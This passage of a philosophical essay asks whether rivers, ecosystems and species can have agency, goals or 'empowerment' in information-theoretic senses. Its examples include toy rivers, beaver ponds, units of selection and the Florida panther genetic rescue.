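Kenton and colleagues do not discuss rivers, but we can imagine the experiment. Bulldozers regrade the plain so that the largest flood sends the bed to position 1 and the smallest to position 4, the reverse of before. In every later season, the floods still come in the same sizes and with the same frequencies, because the rain in the hills does not depend on where the bed goes.

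Real rivers are more complicated, because they do respond to some changes downstream. If a dam raises the level of a lake, the river slows down for some distance above it, which one might call an adaptation. But Kenton and colleagues also require that the response disappear when the action no longer has any effect, and the river fails this condition. Suppose pumps hold the lake at its new level however much water the river delivers. The flow then makes no difference to the lake, but the water upstream is just as slow as before, because the lake is physically holding it back. A mouse, by contrast, would have no reason to change direction when the cheese moved if its direction made no difference to anything.

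A modeller can't include every possible aim, so a defender of the river might object, with some force, that the experiment misses the river's real one. But the model only needs to include an intermediate step towards that aim, provided that the step matters to the agent and the agent has a chance to respond to the change. If the river were aiming at anything by way of the position of its bed, reversing the link between floods and positions should sooner or later change the floods.

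Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat as a borderline case. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat on its own therefore fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change to the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

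So perhaps the test should also take into account how a river was created. Rock, slope and climate create a natural river, and none of these depended on where floods would later move the bed, so the river fails. A canal passes because its engineers would have dug it elsewhere if water ran differently. The toy river also passes on the third reading, which counts the operator as part of the agent, because the operator herself passes. The most heavily engineered rivers therefore do best on the test, which is roughly the opposite of what campaigners for free-flowing rivers have in mind.

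A beaver is harder to judge than either. It repairs a breach in its dam, but that isn't enough, because a thermostat also reacts when the room gets cold. The test is whether the beaver would behave differently if dams *worked* differently. Imagine a stream with a bed so porous that no dam can hold water. If the beaver eventually gives up and builds somewhere else, it passes. If it keeps piling up sticks for the rest of its life, the beaver on its own is like the thermostat, with natural selection in place of a designer. Most mammals can learn from results, so I expect a beaver to pass for at least some of what it does. Watching beavers could settle that question, but the difference from the river is clear either way.

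Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the test's result depends on which variables are in the model. If a real decision is missing but its direct effects are present, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. If a model of the regulated river omits the gate, for example, the procedure labels the position of the bed as a decision. If position 2 stopped protecting the town, the bed would soon lie in position 3, and an observer who didn't know about the operator might conclude that the river was looking after the town. A positive result is good evidence that there is an agent somewhere behind the variable, but that agent may not be the one named in the model's title.

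### The environment has empowerment too

There is a more general reason not to infer agency from a positive number. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent and its environment as the same kind of thing: a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probabilities of the next signal. The agent receives observations and sends actions, and the environment does the reverse. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

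Abel and colleagues then define an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its actions. A machine that does the same thing whatever it observes has no plasticity. Their first main result is that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. This is not surprising given the symmetry, since any influence one side receives is influence the other side has.

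Suppose a farmer on the plain has four fields, one suited to each of the river's four positions. Each spring she checks where the riverbed is and plants the matching field. If the positions are equally likely, 2 bits a year pass from the river to her planting, so her plasticity and the river's empowerment over her are both 2 bits. If she later starts planting the same field every year out of habit, the river's empowerment over her drops to zero, although nothing about the river has changed. A four-sided die would also have had 2 bits of empowerment over her if she had used it to choose the field.

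The river's empowerment over the farmer also depends on whether the river could have behaved differently. Abel and colleagues point out that when the environment is deterministic, any agent's plasticity in it is zero, because the environment could not have gone any other way. If the floods followed a schedule that nothing could alter, the river's actual empowerment over the farmer would be zero, even though she still moved from field to field each year. To get a positive number, someone has to specify a range of ways the river might have behaved. Abel and colleagues suggest treating these as interventions by an outside experimenter, which makes sense for a river but means that the options belong to the experimenter.

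More tentatively, they suggest that a system that takes inputs and gives outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They call this speculation and leave the full analysis for later. A river would qualify rather easily. Its inputs could be the rain and the present state of its bed, and its output the flood. The rain affects the flood, and the flood affects the bed, so both numbers are positive. The mirror result implies that an agent's environment is also an agent, because each of the environment's two numbers equals one of the agent's. So whenever the mouse counts as an agent, the strip of ice and cheese does too. A definition this broad may be useful as mathematics, but it gives no particular support to the claim that a river can be empowered, since it would support the same claim about the farmer's field.

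### Counting futures instead of actions

Since all these difficulties come from the action variable, it is natural to look for a measure that does without one. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define a quantity that depends only on where a system is now and which paths it might take from there. In their notation, the causal path entropy of a starting state X over a horizon τ is

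S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | start) ln Pr(path | start),

where the integral runs over all paths of length τ, and the constant k_B only sets the units. It is the entropy of the previous section applied to whole futures. They also define a force that pushes a system towards states from which more varied futures are available.

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, objects behave in ways that look surprisingly intelligent. A particle moves to the middle of its box, and a cart swings a hanging pole upright and balances it. A disc that is too large to enter a tube knocks a smaller disc into it, which frees a third disc that was stuck inside. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that their results may lead to measures of adaptiveness for systems as large as planetary ecosystems, so the idea could extend to a river. But the science writer Philip Ball (2013) points out that the researchers imposed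 the force, and nothing in these systems gave the particles a reason to follow it. Salge and colleagues regard the idea as at best a simpler "proto-empowerment", without the "bubble of autonomy" that surrounds a cognitive agent.

If the operator of the toy river's gate always uses the same setting, the river has only one possible future and its causal entropy is 0 bits. Without the gate, and with floods in the proportions given earlier, the entropy is 1.23 bits a season, which favours the restoration. But keeping the gate and connecting it to a lottery machine that picks a setting at random each season gives 2 bits a season, or 20 bits over ten seasons, against 12.3 for the river without the gate. An AI maximising the river's causal entropy would therefore keep the gate and install the lottery machine.

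The same holds beyond the toy model. Kappen (2013) shows in *Comment* that when each step depends only on the present state plus random noise, the entropy of a path is a sum of one term per step, and that for the usual bell-shaped noise each term depends only on how large the noise is. If there is a single noisy variable, doubling the variance of the noise adds half a bit at every step. Kappen uses this result to argue against the force. If the noise is equally large in every state, the path entropy is also the same in every state, so the force is zero. He concludes that the force cannot explain the balancing pole or the particle in the box, though he allows that with hidden variables it might explain the tool-use and cooperation examples. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because the sum is enough to show that a noisier river gets a higher score.

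Empowerment avoids this by subtracting the noise term, H(S′ | A). A lamp that flickers at random has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the position of the switch beside it removes none of that, so the switch gives no empowerment. Causal entropy has no action variable, so it has no such term to subtract. Removing the action variable removes the arbitrary choice, but also the only part of the formula that distinguished influence from randomness.

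The quantity may also describe our knowledge of the river rather than the river itself. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of moving agents, describes the principle as an assertion about our knowledge of a system's future path, based on an assumption of maximum ignorance. On that interpretation, if a fire destroyed the flood records, the quantity would increase because we could rule out fewer of the river's possible futures, but it would be odd to call that a gain for the river.

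### Rivers that shape land and lives

All of this assumes that options are things one selects. *Power and politics across species boundaries* (2024), an article on justice for rivers and the species in them, comes from a tradition that would not accept that assumption. The article treats rivers as living entities and reports several Indigenous accounts in which a river is a person or an actor. A Krenak author describes the Rio Doce in Brazil, which the Krenak call Watu, as their grandfather and "a person, not a resource". For the Māori, rivers have agency, power and a life force, and are ancestors of particular groups. Aboriginal Australians understand the Martuwarra Fitzroy River as a living being in reciprocal relations with people, animals, plants and spirits.

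One can make a good case that rivers have agency without claiming that they deliberate. A large river determines where people can build, what they can grow and how far the fish can travel, and over time it forms the land itself. When historians say that a dynasty had power over a valley, they often mean something similar, that it set the terms on which everybody else lived there. On this view, a definition that requires selection among alternatives is modelled on a person making choices, so it is no surprise that rivers don't meet it. The article also makes a political argument. How people describe the world influences what they do to it, and the habit of describing water as mere material has gone along with damming and diverting it. Dams may look normal to engineers, but they can also impose power on everything else that lives in or from the river.

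The article seems to me largely right about animals, which provide much of its evidence. Beavers on the Columbia River built dams across property lines and interrupted irrigation schemes. In Missouri, where hunting and habitat loss had almost wiped out the otters by the mid-1930s, the state began to reintroduce them in the early 1980s. The otters repeatedly bred and spread in ways nobody had expected, and policies changed in response. Surprising people is not enough for power, since a lottery machine can do that too, but otters can also choose where to go based on what they find there. It therefore makes sense to say they had some control over how the project turned out, though it doesn't follow that the water had any.

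Supporters of the river could reply that the toy example defines the river too narrowly. If the river includes its whole catchment and the rain that falls on it, nothing outside the river sets its flow, which answers the objection about the weather. But this larger river still fails the test of adaptation, because the rain does not change when bulldozers alter what the floods do to the bed.

"Reciprocal" could also mean that a river changes its behaviour according to how people treat it, and does so for the sake of the results. Such a river would pass the test and have options in the full sense. Both sides could then accept the same account of power and disagree about what rivers do. There is no hydrological evidence that rivers respond this way, though someone who regards the river as an ancestor may not think hydrology is the right place to look. Calling a river a grandfather can also be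 a statement about kinship and its duties. This claim doesn't require the river to control anything, since people have duties even to grandfathers who can no longer do anything.

If a river's power is simply its effects on land and lives, then giving it more power means giving it larger effects. Clearing the forest from the hills and straightening the tributaries are well-known ways to do that, because the floods downstream will be higher and will reshape more of the valley. I doubt that anyone who defends a river's agency would call this empowering the river, which suggests that they want something other than larger effects for it.

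Campaigners against dams seem to want people to stop controlling the river. In the toy example, removing the gate reduces the operator's empowerment over the riverbed from 2 bits to zero. Campaigners can demand that change without claiming that the river has options. Calling it empowerment of the river requires more, because ending control over something doesn't always give it power. Unlocking a prisoner's door increases her power because she can now decide whether to walk out. When a wall collapses, its stones are free of the mason's design, but they have no more power than they had in the wall.

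## Whether ecosystems and species have goals

An ecosystem seems to have a better claim to having options than a river does, because animals live in it. For example, beavers living in a pond can build their dam higher or let it leak. If we count what the beavers do as something the pond does, the pond has options too. It is less clear that any of those options would be better for the pond than another.

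Goals would help here because they determine which differences matter. Suppose the beavers can build the dam to either of two heights, and only one of them holds enough water for a dry summer. They can also finish the dam with any of eight patterns of sticks, which affect nothing else. Like the useless toggles, the pattern gives more empowerment than the height (3 bits against 1). A beaver needs the pond to last, so controlling the height matters more to the beaver. We can say the same of the pond only if the pond aims to last. When a beaver pond drains, it often becomes a meadow, which is also an ecosystem, so it is hard to say that anything except the beavers has failed.

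### Cahen's argument

Many environmental philosophers think that a plant has interests, although it feels nothing, because it pursues biological goals such as growth and reproduction. In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen warned against extending this reasoning to ecosystems. He was asking whether we owe anything to ecosystems themselves, but his argument depends on a claim about goals that is just as relevant to power. It can be set out as follows:

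1. We owe moral consideration to an ecosystem itself only if it has interests.
2. The goals of a system can give it interests. The byproducts of what its parts do cannot.
3. An ecosystem's apparent goals, such as stability, are byproducts of the behaviour of its organisms, unless natural selection acts on whole communities.
4. According to mainstream ecological and evolutionary theory, selection does not act on whole communities.
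5. So the apparent goals of ecosystems are byproducts, and they give us no reason to owe ecosystems anything.

The distinction in step 2 is familiar from human crowds. People who cut across a park on their way to the station wear a straight path in the grass. The path is useful, and it comes back whenever the gardeners reseed the grass. But nobody was trying to make a path, and it would be odd to say that the crowd was.

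Fertiliser washes into a pond, algae multiply and the water turns green. Water fleas then eat the algae and multiply until the water is clear again. Each flea was only feeding, although the pond seems to have repaired itself, and the water would have cleared even if clear water had never benefited any pond.

Natural selection could change this because most of these philosophers define biological goals in terms of it. John Basl's *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* illustrates their account with the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is the heart's purpose because animals have hearts today as a result of how pumping helped their ancestors, whereas the noise did nothing for them. By the same standard, clear water would be a goal of the pond if ponds that cleared themselves had left more descendants than other ponds and this one had inherited the tendency.

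The height of trees gives some support to step 4. If every maple in a wood grew to half its present height, each would get about as much light as now and need much less timber. But a single maple that stayed short would be shaded by the others. We should expect this wasteful growth if selection acts on individual trees, but it would be surprising if selection acted mainly on whole woods.

### What selection acts on

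Basl's paper is about the stronger position that organisms have goals and collections of organisms never do. Defenders of this position who derive goals from natural selection must show that selection acts only on organisms. Basl adds that the goals must be non-arbitrary, meaning they do not depend on how we choose to look at the system, and non-derivative, meaning they are not really the goals of something else. He argues that none of the three main families of views about selection meets all these demands.

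One of his examples is a population in which every animal has a partner for life. Sharers split the food they gather with their partner, and selfish animals keep theirs. In an invented case with 100 pairs, 40 consist of two sharers, 40 of two selfish animals and 20 of one of each. Every animal in a sharing pair leaves four offspring like itself, and every animal in a selfish pair leaves three. In a mixed pair, the selfish animal leaves four and the sharer two. Although selfish animals do better in mixed pairs, the 100 sharers leave 360 offspring and the 100 selfish animals only 320, so sharers go from 50% of the population to 53%.

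Multi-level realists say that this is in fact selection among pairs, and that larger groups could be selected in the same way. If they are right, groups can have goals too. Conventionalists reply that we could equally well call it selection among individuals, since the average sharer leaves 3.6 offspring and the average selfish animal 3.2, and that neither description is uniquely correct. That would allow someone to say that only organisms undergo selection, but then which things have goals would depend on which description we chose, which violates both of Basl's conditions.

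Reductionists hold that selection acts only at a low level. If that level is the gene, then goals belong to genes, and organisms are the vehicles by which genes get copied. If vehicles have goals too, then so do groups that are vehicles. Other reductionists start from the general principle that selection acts on anything that varies, reproduces more or less successfully as a result, and passes the difference on. These conditions don't mention organisms, so these reductionists have to show that only organisms meet them. The biologist George C. Williams argued on grounds of simplicity that we should not explain a trait by selection on groups if selection at a lower level is enough. Basl answers that if no groups meet the conditions, group selection is unavailable as an explanation anyway, and if some do, accepting that selection acts on them is not extravagant.

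The philosopher Katie McShane published a similar criticism in 2014. She points out that "what selection acts on" might mean the things that get copied, which are genes; the things that interact with the environment, which include organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems; or the things that come to show adaptations, which are either species or genes. None of these meanings applies only to organisms.

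The last meaning does not necessarily give goals to species, because a species can accumulate adaptations that do not exist for its benefit. If maples became taller over many generations, the species changed, but the extra height helped individual trees reach the light.

McShane also objects that selection is a poor guide to what is good for an organism now. If early spring warmth used to mean that winter was over, selection may have favoured trees that came into leaf at the first warm spell. In a changed climate, the same habit may expose their leaves to frost. This seems a good objection to identifying a tree's interests with whatever helped its ancestors. It is a weaker objection to saying the tree has goals, because people also have goals that harm them.

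Her third criticism is that organisms resemble ecosystems. A human body contains thousands of species of bacteria, which help regulate its metabolism and immune system. If such collections cannot have interests, neither can we. This shows that being a collection does not rule out having goals. But it is not evidence that any particular pond has them, and McShane claims only to have removed an obstacle to the idea of ecosystem welfare.

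Cahen's conclusion therefore still holds for most ecosystems, though it now depends on evidence about them. Basl thinks that whole ecosystems and species are unlikely to be units of selection, but that beehives, ant colonies and close symbiotic communities may well be. He also cites experiments from 2000 in which Swenson and colleagues artificially selected microbial ecosystems, in one case for their ability to break down the pollutant 3-chloroaniline. In this kind of selection, the researchers choose which communities to start the next generation from.

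A wild pond usually has no single parent pond, because birds and floods bring it eggs and seeds from many places. A lichen is a better candidate for having goals, because it can spread in fragments that contain both the fungus and its algae, so a partnership that works well can leave more partnerships like itself. Species can also have descendants, since one species can split into two. But for selection to give species goals, some species would also have to split more often or last longer *because* of traits that they pass on to their descendants. The survival of wolves as a species does not show this, since it could simply result from individual wolves surviving and breeding.

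### Goals without selection

Goals might have a source other than selection. Lawrence Johnson argues in *A Morally Deep World* that species, ecosystems and the whole biosphere have interests, according to a 1992 review in *Choice*. Johnson regards a species as an individual that persists through time. Critics have pointed out that persistence alone cannot be enough, because a rock also persists. He therefore adds that a species is a living process that outlasts each of its members, much as a body outlasts its cells.

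This is close to a family of theories in which a system has ends if its own parts and processes keep it going. Unlike Cahen's argument, these theories do not require selection, and Basl notes that their supporters accept that the theories may apply to collections of organisms. In the beaver pond, plants feed the beavers, the beavers maintain the dam, and the dam keeps the ground wet enough for the plants. But a candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, and philosophers generally want a theory of biological goals to exclude flames. Cahen could also ask why the upkeep of the pond is any more of a goal than the upkeep of the path across the park, which makes walking easier and so attracts the people who keep it bare.

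Machines create a similar difficulty. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Parisa Moosavi discusses what philosophers sometimes call the Problem of Scope, which is that if functional organisation is enough for interests, then artefacts seem to have interests too. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl accepts that if trees and other organisms without feelings have interests because they have goals, then machines have interests too.

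The obvious reply is that a machine's goals belong to the people who made it. Basl considers two things this might mean. It might mean that the machine exists only because people have a use for it. But the same is true of a field of corn, and a drought would still be bad for the corn if the farmer had abandoned it. Or it might mean that we cannot explain the machine's goals without mentioning its designer's intentions. But a parent can strongly influence a child's choice of career, and a promotion in that career still benefits the child. The child is not a very good comparison, since a child can grow up and change careers while a machine can't change its goals. But a maple can't change its goals either, so this difference does not separate trees from machines.

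The implication is awkward if interests create strong moral claims. Basl makes it less so by arguing that the legitimate interests of beings with minds always take priority over interests of this kind. He thinks it would be permissible to grow and destroy a million trees to learn something important about the origins of plant life, if nobody suffered any other harm. The implication is less awkward for a theory of empowerment, since few people would object to saying that a robotic vacuum cleaner gained options when its owner opened a door.

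But counting a designer's goals as the ecosystem's would favour artificial ponds over wild ones, much as the test for agency favoured canals over natural rivers. If a gardener stocks a pond with water fleas to keep it clear, clear water counts as one of the pond's goals. A wild pond could contain the same species in the same numbers and have no goal. An AI that empowered ecosystems according to their goals would have a reason to help the garden pond but not the wild one.

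### Inferring goals from behaviour

The same behaviour fits many goals, so we can't avoid questions about origins just by watching what an ecosystem does. If a pond always clears after a bloom, its goal could be clear water or plenty of water fleas. It could also be green water, if the pond is very bad at achieving it. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general point that behaviour alone does not determine goals, because we also need to know how competently the system pursues them.

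Requiring consistency might rule out the sillier interpretations. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set out a strict version of this requirement. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world.) On their account, we may interpret a machine as an agent if its internal states correspond to beliefs that change with new inputs as the laws of probability require, and if its outputs are always the best actions for reaching some goal, given those beliefs.

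A machine with no outputs can still meet the condition on beliefs. We can also interpret it as taking "actions" that influence the world it has beliefs about, although, as Biehl and Virgo say, these remain "confined to the interpretation". They define goals only for machines with outputs. But a machine with only one possible output, like the carriage on its track, would do the same thing whatever its goal, so it fits the goals of clear water and green water equally well.

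More outputs alone do not solve the problem. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent with one another but allow them to be false, so we can interpret a system as believing that nothing it does affects the world. All its actions are then equally good, and if we count ties as optimal, its behaviour fits any goal about the state of the world. For example, we could interpret a beaver that spends its life building dams as wanting a dry valley and believing that dams have no effect on water. The consistency requirement allows this interpretation, and we reject it because of what we know about beavers.

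Further evidence about an ecosystem might narrow the choice of goal, and selection history would do so for the few communities that have one. Repair after a disturbance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Repair may also point to more than one goal. Some shallow lakes can resist small disturbances both when clear and when murky, so an observer who inferred a lake's goal from the condition it returned to would reach different conclusions depending on which condition the lake was in at the time.

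A better test would separate the good of the whole from the good of its members. Suppose someone gives the water fleas a food they prefer to algae. If clearing the water was only a byproduct of feeding, they will leave the algae alone and the pond will stay green. If it was a goal of the pond, something else should respond to the green water by clearing it. Nothing in ordinary ecology suggests that this would reliably happen. A worker bee, by contrast, may die from stinging an intruder, which does her no good but protects the colony. Her sting can be explained by selection on colonies or on the genes their members share. There is therefore much better reason to attribute a goal to the hive than to the pond.

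Biologists could also interpret the pond as serving the goals of something else. Richard Dawkins pointed out that the lake behind a dam helps the beavers' genes spread, so we can regard it as part of a beaver's equipment, like its teeth. The pond would then have a purpose, but a derivative one in Basl's sense. An AI that made the pond better at serving this purpose would be empowering beavers.

### A tree given water

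A pond without goals might still have a good of its own, perhaps because it can be healthy or unhealthy regardless of how useful it is to people. Cahen would probably disagree, because he thinks a plant's interests come from its goals, and anyone who rejects his view needs another account of what is good for the pond. If there is one, we could use it instead of goals to decide which differences matter. The height of the dam would matter because it affects the pond's health, but the pattern of sticks would not. Premise 2 of the incoherence objection may therefore be wrong to require goals, since having a good of one's own could be enough to make options matter.

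Improving the pond's condition does not necessarily empower it. A tree is a useful test case because water is uncontroversially good for it, if anything is. Suppose a young maple stands between two gaps in the canopy and can grow towards either. In dry conditions, it has a 20% chance of surviving to reach the gap it grows towards, whichever one that is. Watering it raises the chance to 80%. If the outcome is defined as which gap the tree reaches, if any, its empowerment is 0.2 bits without water and 0.8 bits with it. On these figures, the water both benefits and empowers the tree.

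This assumes that the tree itself determines the direction of its growth. Maples grow towards light because doing so helped their ancestors survive, so the tree, like the thermostat but unlike the river, passes the test for agency if we include the process that created it. One could still object that the light determines the direction, just as rain determines the size of a flood. The case for saying that the tree has options is therefore modest, but stronger than the case for the river.

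A change can also benefit a tree without empowering it, or empower it without benefiting it. If a gardener moves the watered maple into a greenhouse with light only from above, it is certain to thrive, but it will grow straight up, so its empowerment is zero. If she leaves it in the wood and opens a third gap, no brighter than the other two, its empowerment rises to 0.8 × log₂ 3 = 1.27 bits, although the tree is no healthier. The water empowered the maple because it kept two directions of growth open, not simply because it was good for the tree.

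For the pond, the equivalent of watering is to stop fertiliser from washing in. The water becomes clearer, which may well benefit the pond if ponds have a good of their own. Some of its animals probably gain options too, such as fish that can now hunt by sight. But the pond itself would gain options only if it did something that depended on the results for the pond, beyond what its animals and plants do for themselves. The water flea test was a way to look for this, and there is little reason to expect a positive result. The clean-up therefore probably empowers some of the inhabitants and, at most, benefits the pond.

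A beehive is different because its foragers visit the flowers that bring in the most food for the colony and go elsewhere when those flowers run out. A beekeeper who moves the hive within reach of a second meadow gives the colony another place to feed, which it will use if the first fails.

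## What it would mean to empower a species

A beekeeper can give a hive more options by moving it, but to give the honeybee as a species more options, we first have to say what a species is. One traditional answer is that it is a class, meaning everything that shares certain properties, as gold is everything made of atoms with 79 protons. But a class doesn't act, and it doesn't change when one of its members does. Melting a gold ring, for example, changes the ring but not gold in general.

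The biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed a different answer in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974). He argued that a species is an individual, in the logician's sense of one particular thing, so its name is a proper name, like "Canada", and it has no defining properties. A tiger is a part of its species, not an instance of it. Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, agreed that species must be historical entities, with a place and a time, to play the role evolutionary theory gives them. According to *Of Endlings*, an essay on the last members of dying species, this view now predominates among philosophers of biology.

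One argument for this view is that species change. The philosopher Bradley Wilson sets it out in *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem*, though he adds that the argument needs more support. If stripes were part of the definition of a tiger, tigers could never evolve to lose them, because the stripeless animals would belong to a new species. Yet species seem able to lose any of their properties through evolution.

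On this view a species is a lineage, a continuous line of ancestors and descendants. A lineage can change, split and end, so it is a better candidate for having power than a class is. But glaciers also change and split, so these capacities are not enough for having power. Ghiselin compares species to firms, but this does not show that a species has decision procedures as a firm does. He defines a species as the largest unit within which organisms compete to reproduce, and competitors need not have a common plan.

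### More power for the members

In the simplest sense, "empowering a species" could mean giving its members more power. If a bridge over a motorway lets every wolf in a valley reach the other side, each wolf has more options. Saying that the species also has more options is just shorthand for this. The shorthand can mislead, because captive breeding can benefit a lineage without benefiting its members.

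Suppose that 40 animals of some species survive in the mountains, where each can reach any of 32 feeding sites by nightfall (5 bits of empowerment). Disease is spreading, and the species has a 30% chance of lasting another century. Keepers catch all 40 and put each in a pen with two rooms (1 bit). This raises the species' chance of lasting the century to 90%, but reduces each animal's empowerment by four-fifths.

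Adding up the members' power doesn't produce a separate quantity that belongs to the species. The 40 wild animals had 200 bits in total, an average of 5 each. If the keepers breed 400 animals with 1 bit each, the total doubles to 400 bits, but the average falls to 1. Someone who wants a single figure for the species has to choose between the total and the average, and both can be calculated from the figures for the individual animals.

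Rolston (1987), in *Duties to Ecosystems*, would deny that the keepers have saved the species. He writes that people can move elephants to zoos, but that the African elephant soon dies as a species without the selection pressures that shaped it and keep it vigorous. "Soon" seems too strong if calves are being born and the keepers plan to release them. But he is right that captivity changes which animals breed. An animal that panics near people may do badly in a pen but very well in the mountains. If his objection holds, the lineage gained less from captivity, but the animals have lost their options either way.

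An individual can also gain options when its species does not. If a zoo moves the last surviving animal of a species into a larger enclosure, the animal gains options, but its lineage gains nothing because the animal has no mate.

### More forms within reach

Over many generations, a lineage can do something that no single animal can, which is to take on a different form. Perhaps a species gains power when it can reach more future forms. A standard formula, the breeder's equation, gives the change in a trait after one generation of selection:

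R = h²S.

Here S is the difference between the trait's average in the animals that breed and its average in the whole population before selection. R is the resulting shift in the next generation's average. The heritability h², between 0 and 1, is the proportion of the variation in the trait due to genetic differences that offspring reliably inherit.

Suppose a population of birds has bills that average 50 mm. In a drought, the birds that breed are mostly those that can reach deep seeds, and their bills average 55 mm, so S is 5 mm. If the heritability is 0.4, R is 2 mm and the next generation averages 52 mm. If it is 0.1, R is 0.5 mm and the next generation averages 50.5 mm. Equally strong selection for short bills would lower the average to 48 mm or 49.5 mm, respectively. The next generation's average can therefore fall within a 4 mm range at the higher heritability, but only a 1 mm range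 at the lower. If we count averages half a millimetre apart as different outcomes, there are nine possible outcomes at the higher heritability and three at the lower, or 3.17 bits and 1.58 bits.

These bits measure the environment's influence over the birds' lineage, which is the lineage's plasticity in Abel and colleagues' sense, not its empowerment. The drought sets S, the input to the calculation, much as the rain set the river's flow, so the bits don't measure a range of choices open to the lineage. A more heritable bill makes the lineage easier to push in either direction. If a breeder replaced the drought and decided which birds could mate, the 3.17 bits would measure her empowerment.

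Heritability can also rise without any new genetic variation. Suppose the genetic part of the variance in bill length is 4 mm² and the rest, 36 mm², comes from differences in how well the chicks ate. The heritability is 4/40 = 0.1. If a warden feeds all the chicks the same diet and the variance from feeding drops to 6 mm², the heritability becomes 4/10 = 0.4. The birds now vary less, so keeping S at 5 mm would take stricter selection.

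A defender of the lineage has a better reply here than the defender of the river had. The river failed the test of Kenton and colleagues because its floods stayed the same when their effects changed. But if long bills started to snap, short-billed birds would leave more young and average bill length would fall. The lineage changes in response to how well its traits work, which looks a lot like adaptation by an agent.

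But selection can favour what helps individuals even when it harms the whole population, as with the height of maples. Suppose long-billed birds uproot seedlings as they dig, leaving less food for the whole population every year, but still eat better than their shorter-billed neighbours. Bills will keep getting longer even if this drives the population to extinction, because nothing in the process responds to the consequences for the lineage as a whole.

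Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that natural evolution increases the empowerment of the organisms it produces, because senses and limbs that make no useful difference to each other are a waste. They do not regard the hypothesis as established. Even if it is true, the gain belongs to the organisms, and it need not appear in every organ. For example, they expect fish that live in permanent darkness to lose some of their vision as they adapt, since eyes use energy and are no use there.

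### A longer future

Much of conservation has a simpler aim, which is for the species to still exist in a hundred years. An AI could make that more likely. An extinct lineage can't have any power, so survival matters to anyone who thinks lineages have some. But a species can survive longer without gaining power, just as a prisoner with an excellent doctor may live longer than she would have outside while having less control over her life.

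A species' chance of survival can even improve while the number of forms it can evolve into shrinks. Suppose an annual wildflower has a 60% chance of lasting two centuries in its meadow. Botanists collect all its seeds and store them in a freezer, where the chance is 99%. In the meadow, the flower would have gone through up to 200 generations and might have changed a good deal. In the freezer there are no generations, so the breeder's equation doesn't apply and the flower doesn't change. The option to sow the seeds later belongs to whoever controls the freezer, not to the flower.

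### The Florida panther

By the early 1990s, only about 20 to 25 adult panthers survived in the swamps of southern Florida. The Florida panther is a subspecies of the puma, which lives across much of the Americas and was not about to disappear. But the panthers were an isolated lineage, and population models predicted a 95% chance that they would go extinct within two decades. More than 80% of the males born from 1990 to 1992 had at least one undescended testicle.

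In September 1994, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, experts drew up a plan to bring in pumas from the closest subspecies, in Texas, without swamping the Florida population's local adaptations. Managers released eight wild Texas females the following year, and five of them bred. Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Restoration of the Florida Panther*, studied the results using data from 591 animals sampled between 1978 and 2009. The minimum count of adults varied between 24 and 32 in the decade before the release and had reached at least 95 by 2003.

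Johnson and colleagues also measured heterozygosity, which is how often an animal inherits different versions of a stretch of DNA from its two parents. They summarize the result as a doubling, which is true of the first-generation crosses (33.6%, against 16.7% for purebred panthers), but the average for the whole population rose only from 18.4% to 25%. Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity but did not swamp ancestral genotypes*, later sequenced whole genomes and found that heterozygosity in the mixed population was more than twice the level in four purebred animals.

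It is hard to know how much of the population growth came from the Texas females, because over roughly the same period public bodies and private groups protected more than 120,000 hectares of panther habitat and built underpasses beneath roads. Craig Packer makes this point in *A Bit of Texas in Florida*, a commentary published alongside the study, and compares the rescue with the transfer of 16 lions into an inbred population in a fenced South African reserve, where breeding improved but numbers did not rise in the short term. The evidence that mixed ancestry helped individual panthers is stronger, because mixed and purebred animals lived in the same swamps at the same time.

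| What might have increased | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the members | 52% of kittens in the main mixed groups survived their first year, against 24% of purebred and nearly purebred kittens; mixed panthers escaped from trees more often during capture | Probably up for mixed panthers; purebred panthers died in fights at about three times their rate |
| Range of reachable forms | Higher heterozygosity, which is only a rough guide to heritability | Probably up |
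| Chance of persisting | The count of adults roughly tripled | Up for some decades; doubtful after that |
| Purity of the lineage | Observers found no purebred kittens after 2005 | Down |

The doubt about persistence comes from how the rescue worked. Aguilar-Gómez and colleagues found that it reduced how often a panther had two copies of the same harmful gene variant, but did not reduce the number of harmful variants per panther. Many such variants do damage only in pairs, and if the population stays small, relatives will mate and the pairs will return. In the researchers' simulations, with an effective population of 50, fitness dropped again within 20 generations, and after about 100 it was only slightly higher than it would have been without the Texas females.

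Whether the loss of purity matters depends on what the Florida panther is. Among the purebred animals, 90% had kinked tails and 81% had a cowlick on the back, which Johnson and colleagues treat as signs of inbreeding. A naturalist who took the panther to be a class might well have included these features in its definition, and by that definition the rescue would have nearly eliminated it. If the panther is a lineage, the rescue seems instead to have continued it with some ancestry from Texas. Pumas had moved between Texas and Florida in the past, and Aguilar-Gómez and colleagues found no part of the genome in which Texas DNA had completely replaced Florida DNA.

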